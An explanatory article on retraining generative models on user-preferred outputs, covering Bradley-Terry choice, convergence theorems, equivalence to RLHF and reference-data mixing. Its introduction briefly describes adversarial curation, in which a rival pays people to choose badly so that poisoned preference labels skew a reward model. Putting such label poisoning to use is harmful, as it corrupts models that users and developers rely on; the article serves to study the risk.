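# Aligning generative models by retraining on outputs that users prefer, and how manipulated preferences corrupt the loop

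## What a preference-curated training loop is

A preference-curated training loop improves a generative model by repeatedly retraining it on the outputs of its own that people prefer. A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large collection of text, images or other material and then produces new material of the same kind. Its outputs are partly random, so it can answer the same request in several ways, and people can choose the answer they prefer. Training the next version on the chosen answers should make it produce more like them. This can bring a model closer to what its users want more simply than reinforcement learning, the usual method. However, anyone who can influence which answers are chosen can also influence what the model learns to produce.

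Image services offer a simple example of preference curation. In 2023, users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, typed prompts into a public channel on the chat platform Discord. The service returned four pictures for each prompt, and the user asked for a larger version of a favourite. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, downloaded 4,692,751 pictures from the channel's history, with about 1.7 million distinct prompts. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that this dataset contains only the pictures that users chose to enlarge.

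Sun and colleagues were outside researchers who wanted to test how well vision models understand generated images. Other developers have since trained image generators on the collection, JourneyDB. *E-MMDiT* (2025) describes an image model trained on 25 million image-text pairs, 4.4 million of them from JourneyDB. The model in *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) was trained on about 36 million pairs, 4.3 million of them from JourneyDB. Midjourney users' picks therefore still shape new image models, but in these cases they influence other developers' models and don't feed back into Midjourney's own.

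LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, used a model to select good-looking images from the billions of captioned ones it had gathered from the web. It trained a small model to predict how people would rate an image from 1 to 10 (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). Many of the training ratings came from *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* (Biderman), a collection of more than 176,000 scores that users gave to AI-generated pictures. LAION added ratings of 250,000 photographs and 15,000 logos, then used the model to score 2.37 billion web images. About 600 million scored 5 or more, 12 million scored 6 or more, and 625,000 scored 6.5 or more. The developers of Stable Diffusion V1, a widely used image generator, trained it on the images that scored 5 or more.

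Ratings of a few hundred thousand pictures thus determined which of 2.37 billion images a generator would learn from. Ferbach and colleagues relay a warning from the Simulacra documentation that the raters came mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. LAION filtered images from the web at large rather than from one model's output, although Ferbach and colleagues note that those images already included some generated ones.

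### The steps of a round

Selecting some of a model's outputs to serve as training data is called curation, and the whole cycle is a curation loop. One pass through it is a round:

1. The current model produces K outputs for a prompt. At Midjourney K was 4.
2. A user picks one of them, or a reward model (a second model that predicts what users like) picks on users' behalf.
3. The developer gathers the picks into a training set, and may add reference data: real examples, or outputs saved from the first model. The curated share, written η, is the fraction of the training set that consists of picks.
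4. The developer retrains the model on this set.
5. The new model replaces the old one, and the next round begins at step 1.

Retraining in step 4 is ordinary training. A generative model assigns a probability to every output it could produce, and training adjusts its internal numbers until the examples in the training set become more probable. In symbols, the new model is the distribution p that maximises

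(1 − η) × average of log p(x) over the reference data + η × average of log p(x) over the picks.

This formula has no term for preference. The model is trained to imitate outputs that someone has already chosen, and its training data includes neither the rejected outputs nor any scores for the chosen ones.

Preferences enter only at step 2, and they can do so in two ways. The user's pick can go directly into the training set, as with the enlarged Midjourney pictures. Alternatively, the developer can store the choice as a preference label, a record that one output was preferred to another, and train a reward model on many such labels. The reward model then selects outputs, often from among ones that no human has looked at. In an example from *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025), a user sees three outputs and picks the second, which yields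 one label preferring the second to the first and another preferring the second to the third. The choice does not show how the first compares with the third.

The effect of a bad choice depends heavily on the channel. In the direct channel, a careless or dishonest pick puts one poor example into one round's training data. A bad label used to train a reward model shifts the model slightly, which changes the score of every output that resembles the two being compared. Wei and Zhang consider a company that pays people to choose badly on a rival's platform to produce this effect.

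### From choices to a reward

To reason about such loops, researchers need a rule for how people choose. Nearly all of them give each output x a number r(x), its reward, which expresses how strongly people prefer it, and assume that people pick an output with probability proportional to e to the power of its reward. This is Bradley-Terry choice, after the two statisticians who published the pairwise version in 1952. With K outputs on the screen,

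probability of picking output k = exp(r_k) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K)).

Suppose a user chooses among four pictures, one better than the other three, which are equally good, and the gap in reward is 1.1. The reward ratio a is e to the power of that gap, or about 3. The better picture has weight 3 and each of the others has weight 1, so the user picks the better one with probability 3/6, or one half, and each of the others with probability one sixth. If the screen shows only the better picture and one other, the user picks the better one three times in four. Users therefore still pick worse outputs fairly often. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between rewards.

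Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the rule a useful approximation that often works well in practice. However, it assumes that an output has the same reward for every user, and it doesn't account for someone who picks in order to mislead. The true reward is the reward honest users assign, which nobody observes directly. In the narrow sense used for these loops, a model is aligned when its outputs have a high true reward on average.

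A reward model estimates r(x) from preference labels. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model scores two outputs, and the formula above turns the gap between the scores into a probability. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model scored the chosen output 1.1 higher than the rejected one, that probability is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.29. If it scored the chosen output 1.1 lower, the probability is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.39. Training lowers the total penalty over all labels, so a label with the two outputs in the wrong order pushes their scores in the wrong direction.

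The standard use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model by trial and error so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The last step has a brake on it. The training maximises

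average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β sets how hard the brake works. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take each output's new probability divided by its old one, take the logarithm, and average over the outputs of the new model. For a model that used to produce landscapes and portraits equally often, a shift to 75 per cent landscapes is a KL divergence of 0.13, and a shift to 90 per cent is 0.37. If the new model produces anything that the old one never could, the divergence is infinite. The penalty therefore keeps the model inside its old repertoire, where the reward model's scores are more likely to be trustworthy. A curation loop has no such term unless the developer adds one, and mixing in reference data does a similar job.

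### Where the method came from

The first studies of retraining loops did not select which outputs to train on. In 2023 and 2024, Shumailov and colleagues, and separately Alemohammad and colleagues, showed that generative models degrade badly when each generation trains only on the previous one's outputs. This is called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes it to three errors that accumulate over the generations. A finite sample misses some of what the previous model could produce, especially rare outputs. The new model may be unable to represent the distribution of its training data exactly, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit even when one exists.

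How much a model degrades over repeated retraining depends heavily on whether the old data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compared replacing the data in every round with keeping it all and adding the new outputs. Model collapse did not occur when the data accumulated. The supporting theorem concerns linear regression, which is far simpler than an image generator. As *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) restates it, the error grows linearly with the number of rounds under replacement and stays below a fixed bound under accumulation, provided that each round has more examples than the model has dimensions to fit. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) lists several later results that also found unbounded degradation under replacement and bounded degradation under accumulation. Bounded degradation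 can still be harmful, and the 2026 review also warns that even a small proportion of generated data can set off a decline.

The word "collapse" has more than one meaning in this literature. Gerstgrasser and colleagues distinguish between error that grows without limit and a model narrowing to one or a few kinds of output. The second is the main worry when people select the outputs used for retraining, because users can like the outputs more each round even as their variety shrinks. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not study selection, and named human filtering as a question for future work.

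Meanwhile, people who trained language models had been selecting outputs to train on for years, for practical reasons. RLHF with PPO, its usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, was unstable and needed four models in memory at once. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a less demanding routine: sample K answers per prompt, rank them with a reward model, fine-tune the existing model by training it further on the best answer, and repeat until the reward stops rising. The paper tested this on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, using a reward model that agreed with the human label on about 75 per cent of held-out pairs. With K at 32, the average reward rose from 0.772 to 2.294, while PPO reached 2.077.

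The human comparison deserves more weight because the reward model that selected the answers also scored the results. On 100 test prompts, human judges preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, RAFT won 44 times and lost 32. Dong and colleagues also retrained Stable Diffusion on its own pictures, using LAION's aesthetic predictor to judge them. LAION-Aesthetics had not fed a model's outputs back into its training in this way.

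*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar scheme, developed at Google DeepMind and tested on machine translation. A "Grow" step samples many translations from the current model. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the translations that score above a reward threshold, which rises with each step. Sampling takes a lot of compute, and this method gets more use out of each batch. On a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 after ordinary training to 77.8 with one Grow step and 83.1 with two. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the original human translations in the training mixture throughout, partly, they said, because of the risk of model collapse.

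Ferbach and colleagues connected the two lines of work in 2024 by proving that retraining only on the outputs users pick drives the expected reward towards its maximum, even though the developer never computes a reward. Selection is therefore a form of preference optimisation, though it had previously looked like a way to clean training data. A developer may be doing this unintentionally by training on pictures that people chose to enlarge and share.

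### Where developers use it now

Language-model developers generally call the procedure rejection sampling. Lambert, in the November 2026 edition of his book, describes it as "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" for training on preferences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives one of the clearer accounts. Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and used a reward model to choose which answer to train on.

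Much of the newer use is in reasoning and in agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), where the selector is often a test of correctness. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call the technique standard for training agents. For programming tasks, it discards every attempt whose code fails the tests. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical-world tasks. Its developers sampled four attempts per question, kept those with a verifiably correct answer, and favoured questions on which the attempts agreed.

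*daVinci-Agency* (2026) compares retraining with and without selection. The language model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 over five benchmarks before any retraining. Its average fell to 0.205 after fine-tuning on unfiltered attempts at 1,181 tasks, but rose to 0.421 when it was fine-tuned on filtered attempts instead. One round of selection therefore prevented a large loss and produced a small gain over the starting model.

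Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on who is judging it. No such test exists for the tone of a chat answer or the look of a picture, so developers still rely on what people say they prefer.

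## Retraining only on what users pick

In the simplest curation loop, every training example is an output that a user picked, so the curated share η is 1 and there is no reference data. Ferbach and colleagues showed that if the model learns its training data perfectly, the average reward rises every round, and in the long run the model produces only the outputs that users like best among those it could produce at the start. Both results follow from a formula for a single round.

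### How one round changes the model

A model that has learned its training data perfectly produces each output as often as it occurs in that data. When the data consists of users' picks, the retrained model's probability of producing an output x is the probability that a pick is x.

Users can pick x only if it comes up on the screen. It comes up in the first position with probability p(x), the current model's probability of producing it. The user then prefers it to the other K − 1 outputs with the Bradley-Terry probability, which depends on what those other outputs happen to be. Averaging over them gives the chance of a pick from the first position. Since x could equally well come up in any of the K positions, the total is K times as large:

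new p(x) = old p(x) × H(x), where

H(x) = average of K × exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 outputs).

H(x) is the selection weight, the factor by which an output's frequency is multiplied in the next model. An output with a weight of 1.5, for example, becomes 1.5 times as common. If users like everything equally, the fraction is 1/K, the weight is 1 and nothing changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that outputs with higher rewards have higher weights. It also proves that the average weight over the model's outputs is 1, so some outputs can become more common only if others become rarer.

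The weight never exceeds K, because the fraction in the formula is always below 1. The limit exists because users can only pick from the outputs on the screen. Suppose a certain kind of picture makes up 1 per cent of what the model produces. A screen of two contains at least one such picture about 2 per cent of the time, so users can pick that kind at most that often, however much they like it. With four pictures on the screen, the limit is about 4 per cent. A small K therefore limits how far the model can move in one round, and Ferbach and colleagues describe it as a form of regularisation, which means anything that keeps training from going to extremes.

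As K grows, the outputs on each screen become a fair sample of everything the model produces. The sum in the denominator gets close to K times the average of exp(r), the two Ks cancel, and the update becomes

new p(x) = old p(x) × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r).

The average is the same for every output, so it cancels when two outputs are compared. Each round multiplies the odds of one output against another by e to the power of their reward gap.

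If a model has two types of output with a reward ratio of 4, a user who sees one of each picks the better one four times in five. In this example, the better type starts at 10 per cent of outputs, or odds of 1 to 9. For large K, the odds quadruple every round, to 4 to 9, then 16 to 9, 64 to 9 and 256 to 9. For K = 2, a better output has a weight of 1 when it is paired with another of its own type and 2 × 4/5, or 1.6, when it is paired with a worse one. In the first round it is paired with its own type 10 per cent of the time, so its average weight is 1.54 and its share rises to 15 per cent.

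| Share of the better type | K = 2 | K = 4 | Large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After 1 round | 15% | 21% | 31% |
| After 2 rounds | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| After 3 rounds | 34% | 64% | 88% |
| After 4 rounds | 47% | 84% | 97% |

With two outputs per screen, the better type takes nine rounds to reach 97 per cent, compared with four when K is large. This is mainly because 81 per cent of the first round's screens contain only the worse type, so the user's taste makes no difference on them. With four outputs per screen, as at Midjourney, that figure is 66 per cent.

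How large K must be for the large-K formula to be accurate depends on the rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies the same choice rule, but as a way to answer users rather than to collect training data. It proves that the KL divergence between the large-K result and the result for a given K is at most log(1 + V/K), where V is the variance of exp(r) divided by the square of its average. This bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K. In the example above, V is about 0.48, and K = 4 already gives a bound of 0.11. If the better type made up only 1 per cent of outputs and had a reward ratio of 100, V would be about 25, and K would have to be just over 200 to give the same bound. The large-K formula is therefore a poor guide to a service that shows four pictures if the pictures users would really love are rare.

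When a reward model does the selecting, many developers take the highest-scoring output instead of using Bradley-Terry choice, as Dong and colleagues did with 32 answers per prompt. The weight still cannot exceed K, but the size of the reward gap no longer matters. If the better type starts at 10 per cent, 97 per cent of batches of 32 contain at least one example, so its share rises to 97 per cent in a single round even if it is only slightly better. People's inconsistent choices slow the loop down, and always selecting the highest-scoring output removes this protection.

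### Why the reward rises and the differences disappear

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least a certain amount:

new average of exp(r) ≥ old average of exp(r) + ((K − 1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*).

Here r* is the highest reward among the outputs that the first model can produce. The variance measures how much the reward varies across the model's outputs. The model therefore improves quickly when users like some of its outputs much more than others, and hardly improves when they like them all about equally.

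The case of K = 2 shows where the variance comes from. Write A and B for the values of exp(r) of the two outputs on a screen. A user who picked at random would get (A + B)/2 on average. Under Bradley-Terry choice the user gets (A² + B²)/(A + B), which is higher by

(A − B)² / (2(A + B)).

A screen with two equally good outputs adds nothing to the gain, which grows with the square of the difference between the two outputs. Averaged over random pairs, the squared difference is twice the variance. The denominator is at most 4 × exp(r*), and substituting that value gives the guaranteed minimum gain.

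In the example with a reward ratio of 4, exp(r) is 4 for the better type and 1 for the worse, and its average starts at 1.3. On a mixed screen, the user's pick averages 0.9 more than a random pick. Since 18 per cent of screens are mixed, the overall average rises by 0.162 in the first round, compared with the theorem's guaranteed minimum of 0.101. For large K, the actual rise is 0.62 and the minimum is about 0.20, so the average can rise considerably faster than the theorem guarantees.

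The theorem is about the average of exp(r), which gives extra weight to very good outputs, whereas alignment here means a high average of r itself. Ferbach and colleagues show that the share of outputs above any given reward level never decreases from one round to the next, so the average of r cannot decrease either.

The long-run result takes two further steps. The first shows that the variance shrinks towards zero. The average of exp(r) can never exceed exp(r*), so its rises have a finite sum, and because each rise is at least a fixed fraction of the variance, the variances have a finite sum too. The variance would also shrink to zero if the model settled on equally mediocre outputs, so the second step rules this out. The share of outputs close to the best never falls below its starting value. While the average is clearly below the maximum, the model must therefore be producing both near-best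 outputs and worse ones, which keeps the variance above a fixed level and raises the average by at least a fixed amount each round. This can happen only a limited number of times before the average gets close to the maximum.

Suppose the first model also has some positive probability, however small, of producing an output with the top reward. Ferbach and colleagues show that retraining then converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those top outputs. The relative frequencies of these outputs stay the same, because outputs with equal reward get equal selection weight. For example, if the first model produced 6 per cent oil paintings and 2 per cent watercolours, and users liked both equally and better than everything else, the final model would produce 75 per cent oil paintings and 25 per cent watercolours.

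Collapse in this theorem thus means that the outputs no longer differ in reward. A model can keep plenty of variety if many different outputs share the top reward. But if users consistently prefer oil paintings to watercolours, even slightly, watercolours have a lower reward and eventually disappear. Exact ties are probably rare when people judge pictures or text, so in practice the theorem suggests a narrow range of outputs. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting by several different reward functions can preserve more variety.

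The theorem also implies that selection can change how often a model produces its existing outputs but cannot teach it to produce new ones. Each round multiplies the old probabilities by weights, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. Wei and colleagues and Ferbach and colleagues both prove that a distribution stops changing exactly when all its outputs have the same reward. A model that makes only mediocre pictures, all equally liked, would therefore stay the same. If it began to produce even a few better pictures, retraining would make them more common.

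How long this takes depends on how rare the best outputs are at the start. With a reward ratio of 4, a type that starts as one output in a million grows to more than half of all outputs after 10 rounds if K is large, and after 29 rounds if K is 2. Wei and colleagues give a minimum speed that holds whatever else the model produces, if all rewards lie between −1 and 1. For two outputs whose rewards differ by 1, the ratio of the worse one's probability to the better one's falls by at least 7.5 per cent per round when K is 2, and by at least 18 per cent when K is 4. This minimum approaches 63 per cent as K grows.

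*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the model to include random variation between users' preferences. When that variation is set to zero, the long-run distribution matches the one that Ferbach and colleagues found.

### Why the loop is equivalent to RLHF

Nothing in the retraining step mentions a reward or a KL penalty, yet for large K the result is exactly what RLHF would give. After one round, each output's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r(x)). The next round multiplies by exp(r(x)) again. After t rounds,

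p after t rounds is proportional to p at the start × exp(t × r(x)).

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the new model's KL divergence from the starting model. Let q be the distribution proportional to the starting probability times exp(r(x)/β). Writing out the KL divergence shows that the RLHF objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of the new model from q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best model is q. The factor exp(r(x)/β) equals exp(t × r(x)) when β = 1/t.

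In the running example, four rounds multiply the odds of the better type by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256. RLHF with β = 1/4 multiplies them by e^(4 × reward gap), which is also 256. Both methods raise the better type's share from 10 to 97 per cent.

This makes the number of rounds equivalent to β, the penalty weight that RLHF developers choose. One round corresponds to β = 1, ten rounds to β = 0.1, and a hundred rounds to β = 0.01. In RLHF, the penalty stays fixed however long training continues, so the best model under it does not change. In a curation loop without reference data, each further round weakens the equivalent penalty. A developer who retrains on users' favourites with each release therefore moves gradually towards maximising the reward with no penalty. Stopping after a few rounds is one way to keep the penalty.

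A small K weakens the effect of each round. In the example, four rounds at K = 2 bring the better type to 47 per cent, which corresponds to about one and a half rounds at large K, or to a β of about 0.66. Some β always matches exactly when there are only two types of output, but with more types a single β can only approximate the relative frequencies that a small K produces.

The large-K update also produces a model with the highest average reward of any model within the same KL divergence of the starting one, a known result that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* restates. Always taking the single best output doesn't guarantee this. In one example with three possible outputs, it came close to the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence only with a large number of samples, around 50.

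The loop can match RLHF even though its training data contains none of the rejected outputs. Those outputs still influence training because users chose each winner over them. Outputs that usually lose are rarer among the winners than among the model's outputs in general, so the retrained model produces them less often.

The equivalence holds for an idealized form of RLHF, in which the reward is the users' own and training finds the best possible model. Actual RLHF uses a learned reward model and an algorithm that may stop short of the optimum. Some evidence suggests that the two methods share at least one side effect. Ferbach and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made a language model's answers less varied than ordinary fine-tuning did, though the study covered one round of training rather than a loop.

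### What the proof assumes

Ferbach and colleagues assume a model with unlimited capacity, meaning it can represent any distribution. They also assume that training is exact, so the model reproduces the distribution of picks without error after each round, and that the reward stays the same in every round. The formula for one round also depends on all picks coming from a single reward function.

Exact training would require an unlimited number of picks. With a limited number, the sampling errors that contribute to model collapse build up from round to round. Bertrand, Ferbach and colleagues, in *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data*, illustrate this with a simple generative model, a bell curve described by its average and spread. Each round draws a fixed number of points from the current curve and fits a new curve to all of them, with no selection. The expected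 spread shrinks towards zero at a steady rate, even though each estimate of the variance is correct on average. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that collapse is also unavoidable for a broader class of models when each round uses a fixed number of samples and no fresh real data. Increasing the sample size every round can keep the error close to that of the first fit, but not below it.

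Neither of these analyses includes selection, but the same sampling errors affect a loop that selects. They matter most among equally good outputs, where selection has no effect. Under the theorem, oil paintings and watercolours keep their ratio for ever if users like them equally, but a real loop can lose one of them by chance. A type that makes up 0.1 per cent of the picks has an 8 per cent chance of being absent from a training set of 2,500, and after that the model may stop producing it. Users' preferences would not bring it back.

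Limited samples also mean that the loop can miss the best outputs the model could already produce. In the theorem, a type with a probability of one in a million eventually takes over if it has the highest reward. But a developer who generates 50,000 images per round has only about a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one of that type in a given round. In practice, the loop converges on the best outputs that are common enough to appear in the samples, so the outcome depends on the number of images generated per round as well as on K.

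The effect of limited capacity is harder to predict. The formula treats every output separately, so training on one picture changes the probability of another only through the total. A neural network uses the same internal numbers for all its outputs, so learning from one picture also changes how it draws others. It might combine features of several picks into a picture that the first model would almost never have made, which the theorem rules out. It might also get worse at drawing things that were in none of the picks. The proof doesn't show which effect is larger.

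Treating the reward as fixed assumes that users never tire of what they are shown or adapt to it. Wei and colleagues instead let preferences shift towards whatever the model produces. Another simplification is that the model learns only from its own outputs, whereas *When and How Human Curation Backfires* studies several models that train on one another's outputs.

### Experiments with simulated users

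Ferbach and colleagues first tested the theory on two-dimensional artificial data that formed eight clusters. The reward was highest within a fixed distance of the centre of one cluster and fell off beyond that. In each round, a small diffusion model generated 10,000 points, a simulated user chose between pairs of them, leaving 5,000, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch on those. Over eight rounds, the output concentrated in the favoured cluster and disappeared from the others. On a second dataset, shaped like two interlocking crescents, rewarding one crescent eliminated the other from the output.

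A variant of the experiment tested the claim about equally good outputs by making the reward equally high around four of the clusters. The variance of the reward fell to about zero, while the model kept producing points in all four, as the theorem predicts. The model was trained from scratch each round on thousands of two-dimensional points, so these experiments come fairly close to exact training. They confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about larger models.

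The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. The researchers started with an image generator trained on the collection's 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, simulated choices narrowed these to 2,500, and the researchers fine-tuned the generator on that selection. An image classifier with 92.39 per cent test accuracy took the place of the users.

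In the first run, the reward was five times the probability that the classifier gave to "airplane". After 10 rounds the model produced almost nothing but airplanes, and the average reward rose throughout. The reward gap between a clear airplane and a clear frog is 5, which makes the reward ratio about 148, so the simulated users picked the airplane in 99.3 per cent of such comparisons. Few human preferences are that consistent, so this run does not show how fast a collapse would happen in a real service.

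The airplanes' share grew more slowly than it would have if the model had fit the picks perfectly in each round. The experiment kept 2,500 of 50,000 images, or one in 20. If each screen showed 20 images and airplanes started at 10 per cent, the formula for one round predicts that they would make up about 82 per cent after the first round. In the experiment, their share peaked only towards the end of the run, possibly because fine-tuning moves an existing model only part of the way towards its new training data. Ferbach and colleagues fine-tuned because training from scratch took 20 hours each time on a high-end graphics processor. They count this as a difference from their theory, which requires a perfect fit.

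The second run is more informative because its reward did not favour any particular class. The reward was 15 times the highest probability the classifier gave to any of the ten classes, so the simulated users preferred images that were easy to recognise, whatever they showed. In many comparisons, this is a much weaker preference. For example, an image the classifier is 99 per cent sure of beats one it is 95 per cent sure of about 65 per cent of the time. Over 20 rounds, the average confidence rose from about 0.92 to above 0.97. The proportions of the ten classes started out roughly equal and became more and more unequal.

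This happens because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Images from those classes have a slightly higher reward on average, and the loop multiplies that advantage every round. For large K, a class whose weight is 10 per cent above the rest would grow from 10 per cent of the images to 43 per cent in 20 rounds. A reward can thus unintentionally favour a group through any feature that is more common in that group. Similarly, if users of an image service preferred sharp, well-lit pictures, and the model drew some kinds of people more sharply than others, repeated selection would make those people more common in its output.

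Three independent runs with the confidence reward gave similar curves, so the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers did not report a control run that kept 2,500 images at random. Such a run would have shown how much of the imbalance came from repeated fine-tuning on the generator's own images, which could favour certain classes even without selection. The airplane result needs this control less, because the class that took over was the one the researchers had chosen to reward.

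Ferbach and colleagues also measured the quality and variety of the images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, so lower is better. In the airplane run, it rose from about 4 to roughly 100, an increase the researchers attribute mostly to the unequal classes. Precision, which estimates how many generated images look like real ones, increased in both runs. Recall, which estimates how much of the variety of real images the model covers, fell from nearly 0.6 to around 0.2 or below. Because the individual images stayed realistic, a user who looked at one at a time would have had no reason to notice the loss of variety. When the researchers mixed real images into each round, the classes stayed roughly balanced.

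All of these experiments used simulated users programmed to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the results cannot show whether human choices fit the formula well enough for the theorem to apply. The same classifier also determined which images were selected and scored the results. The rising average reward therefore shows that the loop optimises the signal it selects on, but not whether people would like the later images better. Higher precision is some independent evidence that the images did not simply exploit the classifier's mistakes, though it measures realism rather than preference.

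The small size of the models also limits the conclusions. The CIFAR-10 generator makes thumbnails in ten classes, and 20 rounds took about 22 hours. Wei and colleagues, who study changing preferences, also run a test on text, but they use GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a collection of news articles. A modern model can produce far more kinds of output, which might preserve variety for longer or might only make a loss of variety harder to detect.

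The CIFAR-10 generator takes no prompts, so its users compared airplanes with frogs and trucks, a choice that users of a commercial service rarely face. A Midjourney user who asks for a frog chooses among four frogs. Users' requests then determine how often each subject comes up, and selection acts on the different ways of answering the same request. The theorem would apply to each prompt separately. The model would keep drawing frogs for as long as people asked for them, but the frogs would become more and more alike.

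## Choosing how much reference data to mix in

A developer can keep a curation loop from narrowing until only the top outputs remain by adding reference data to the training set in every round. Picks make up the curated share η of the set, and reference data makes up the rest. If the model again learns its training data perfectly, one round gives

new p(x) = (1 − η) × reference p(x) + η × old p(x) × H(x),

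where H(x) is the same selection weight as before. Setting η to 1 gives the loop without reference data, and setting it to 0 ignores users altogether. Most papers use λ = η/(1 − η), the ratio of picks to reference examples, so their λ = 1/2 means that picks are one third of the data.

The first term of the formula doesn't depend on what users chose, so an output keeps at least 1 − η of its frequency in the reference data, however rarely users pick it. At η = 0.9, watercolours that made up 2 per cent of the reference data can fall to 0.2 per cent but no lower. Reference data also repairs some of the damage from limited samples, because a type missing from one round's picks by chance can return in the next.

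### Where the loop settles

Suppose the reference data and the first model's outputs are both half of a better type and half of a worse type, and the reward ratio is again 4. With large K, 80 per cent of the first round's picks are of the better type. At η = 0.5 the training set is half picks and half reference data, so the better type's share rises to 65 per cent. It reaches 69 per cent after the second round and then settles at 70 per cent, where 90 per cent of the picks are of the better type and averaging them with the 50 per cent in the reference data gives 70 per cent again.

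The table shows where the better type's share settles for other values of η, and how far the final model is from the reference data.

| Curated share η | K = 2 | K = 4 | Large K | KL divergence from reference (large K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 53% | 53% | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 57% | 59% | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 68% | 70% | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 79% | 83% | 84% | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 0.45 |
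| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |

A higher η gives a higher reward and less variety. Most of the change comes at high values of η. At large K, raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 17 percentage points, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds another 23.

Reference data also changes the comparison with RLHF, because the loop now settles without being stopped and the equivalent KL penalty levels off instead of weakening every round. In this example, running the loop indefinitely at η = 0.9 gives about the same result as two rounds without reference data, or as RLHF with β of about 0.5. At η = 0.5, the equivalent β is about 1.6.

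With more than two types of output, the mixed loop and RLHF no longer match exactly. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, by Zhao, Fu and Pham, gives a formula for the final model when K is large:

final p(x) = reference p(x) × (1 − η) / (1 − η × exp(r(x))/c),

where c is the average of exp(r) over the final model's own outputs. RLHF multiplies an output's frequency by exp(r(x)/β), which gets as close to zero as the reward is low. The fraction in this formula never falls below 1 − η. That protects unusual outputs that few users choose, but it protects bad ones equally well. If 2 per cent of the reference data is abusive text and users never pick any of it, a loop at η = 0.5 still produces abusive text 1 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to get rid of it has to remove it from the reference data too.

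### What the guarantees say

Ferbach and colleagues prove two results about the mixed loop, both for a first model that matches the reference data. The first is that the reward stays above its starting level. After any number of rounds,

average of exp(r) ≥ reference average + η(1 − η)² × ((K − 1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*),

where the variance is over the reference data and r* is the highest reward found there. The proof relies on the differences in reward that the reference data brings into every round, and counts on nothing else.

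For this reason the guaranteed gain shrinks to zero as η approaches 1, although the actual gain is then at its largest. The factor η(1 − η)² peaks at η = 1/3, but that peak comes from the method of proof and is no reason to choose that value. An appendix to the paper improves the factor to η(1 − η) in the long run, which still shrinks to zero as η approaches 1. For large K, Zhao and colleagues replace the factor with η, which avoids this problem. In the two-type example with large K, the guarantees compare with the actual long-run gain as follows.

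| η | Actual gain in average exp(r) | Ferbach and colleagues, any round | Ferbach and colleagues, long run | Zhao and colleagues, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The second result limits how far the model can move from the reference data. If η is below 1/K, then after any number of rounds

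KL divergence from the reference ≤ log((1 − η) / (1 − Kη)).

Selection can make an output at most K times as common in one round, and selected outputs make up a fraction η of the training set, with reference data making up the rest. If no output is more than R times as common as in the reference data, after the next round none is more than (1 − η) + KηR times as common. When Kη is below 1, this limit never grows past (1 − η)/(1 − Kη). When Kη is 1 or more, the limit grows every round, so the proof gives no bound that holds over all rounds.

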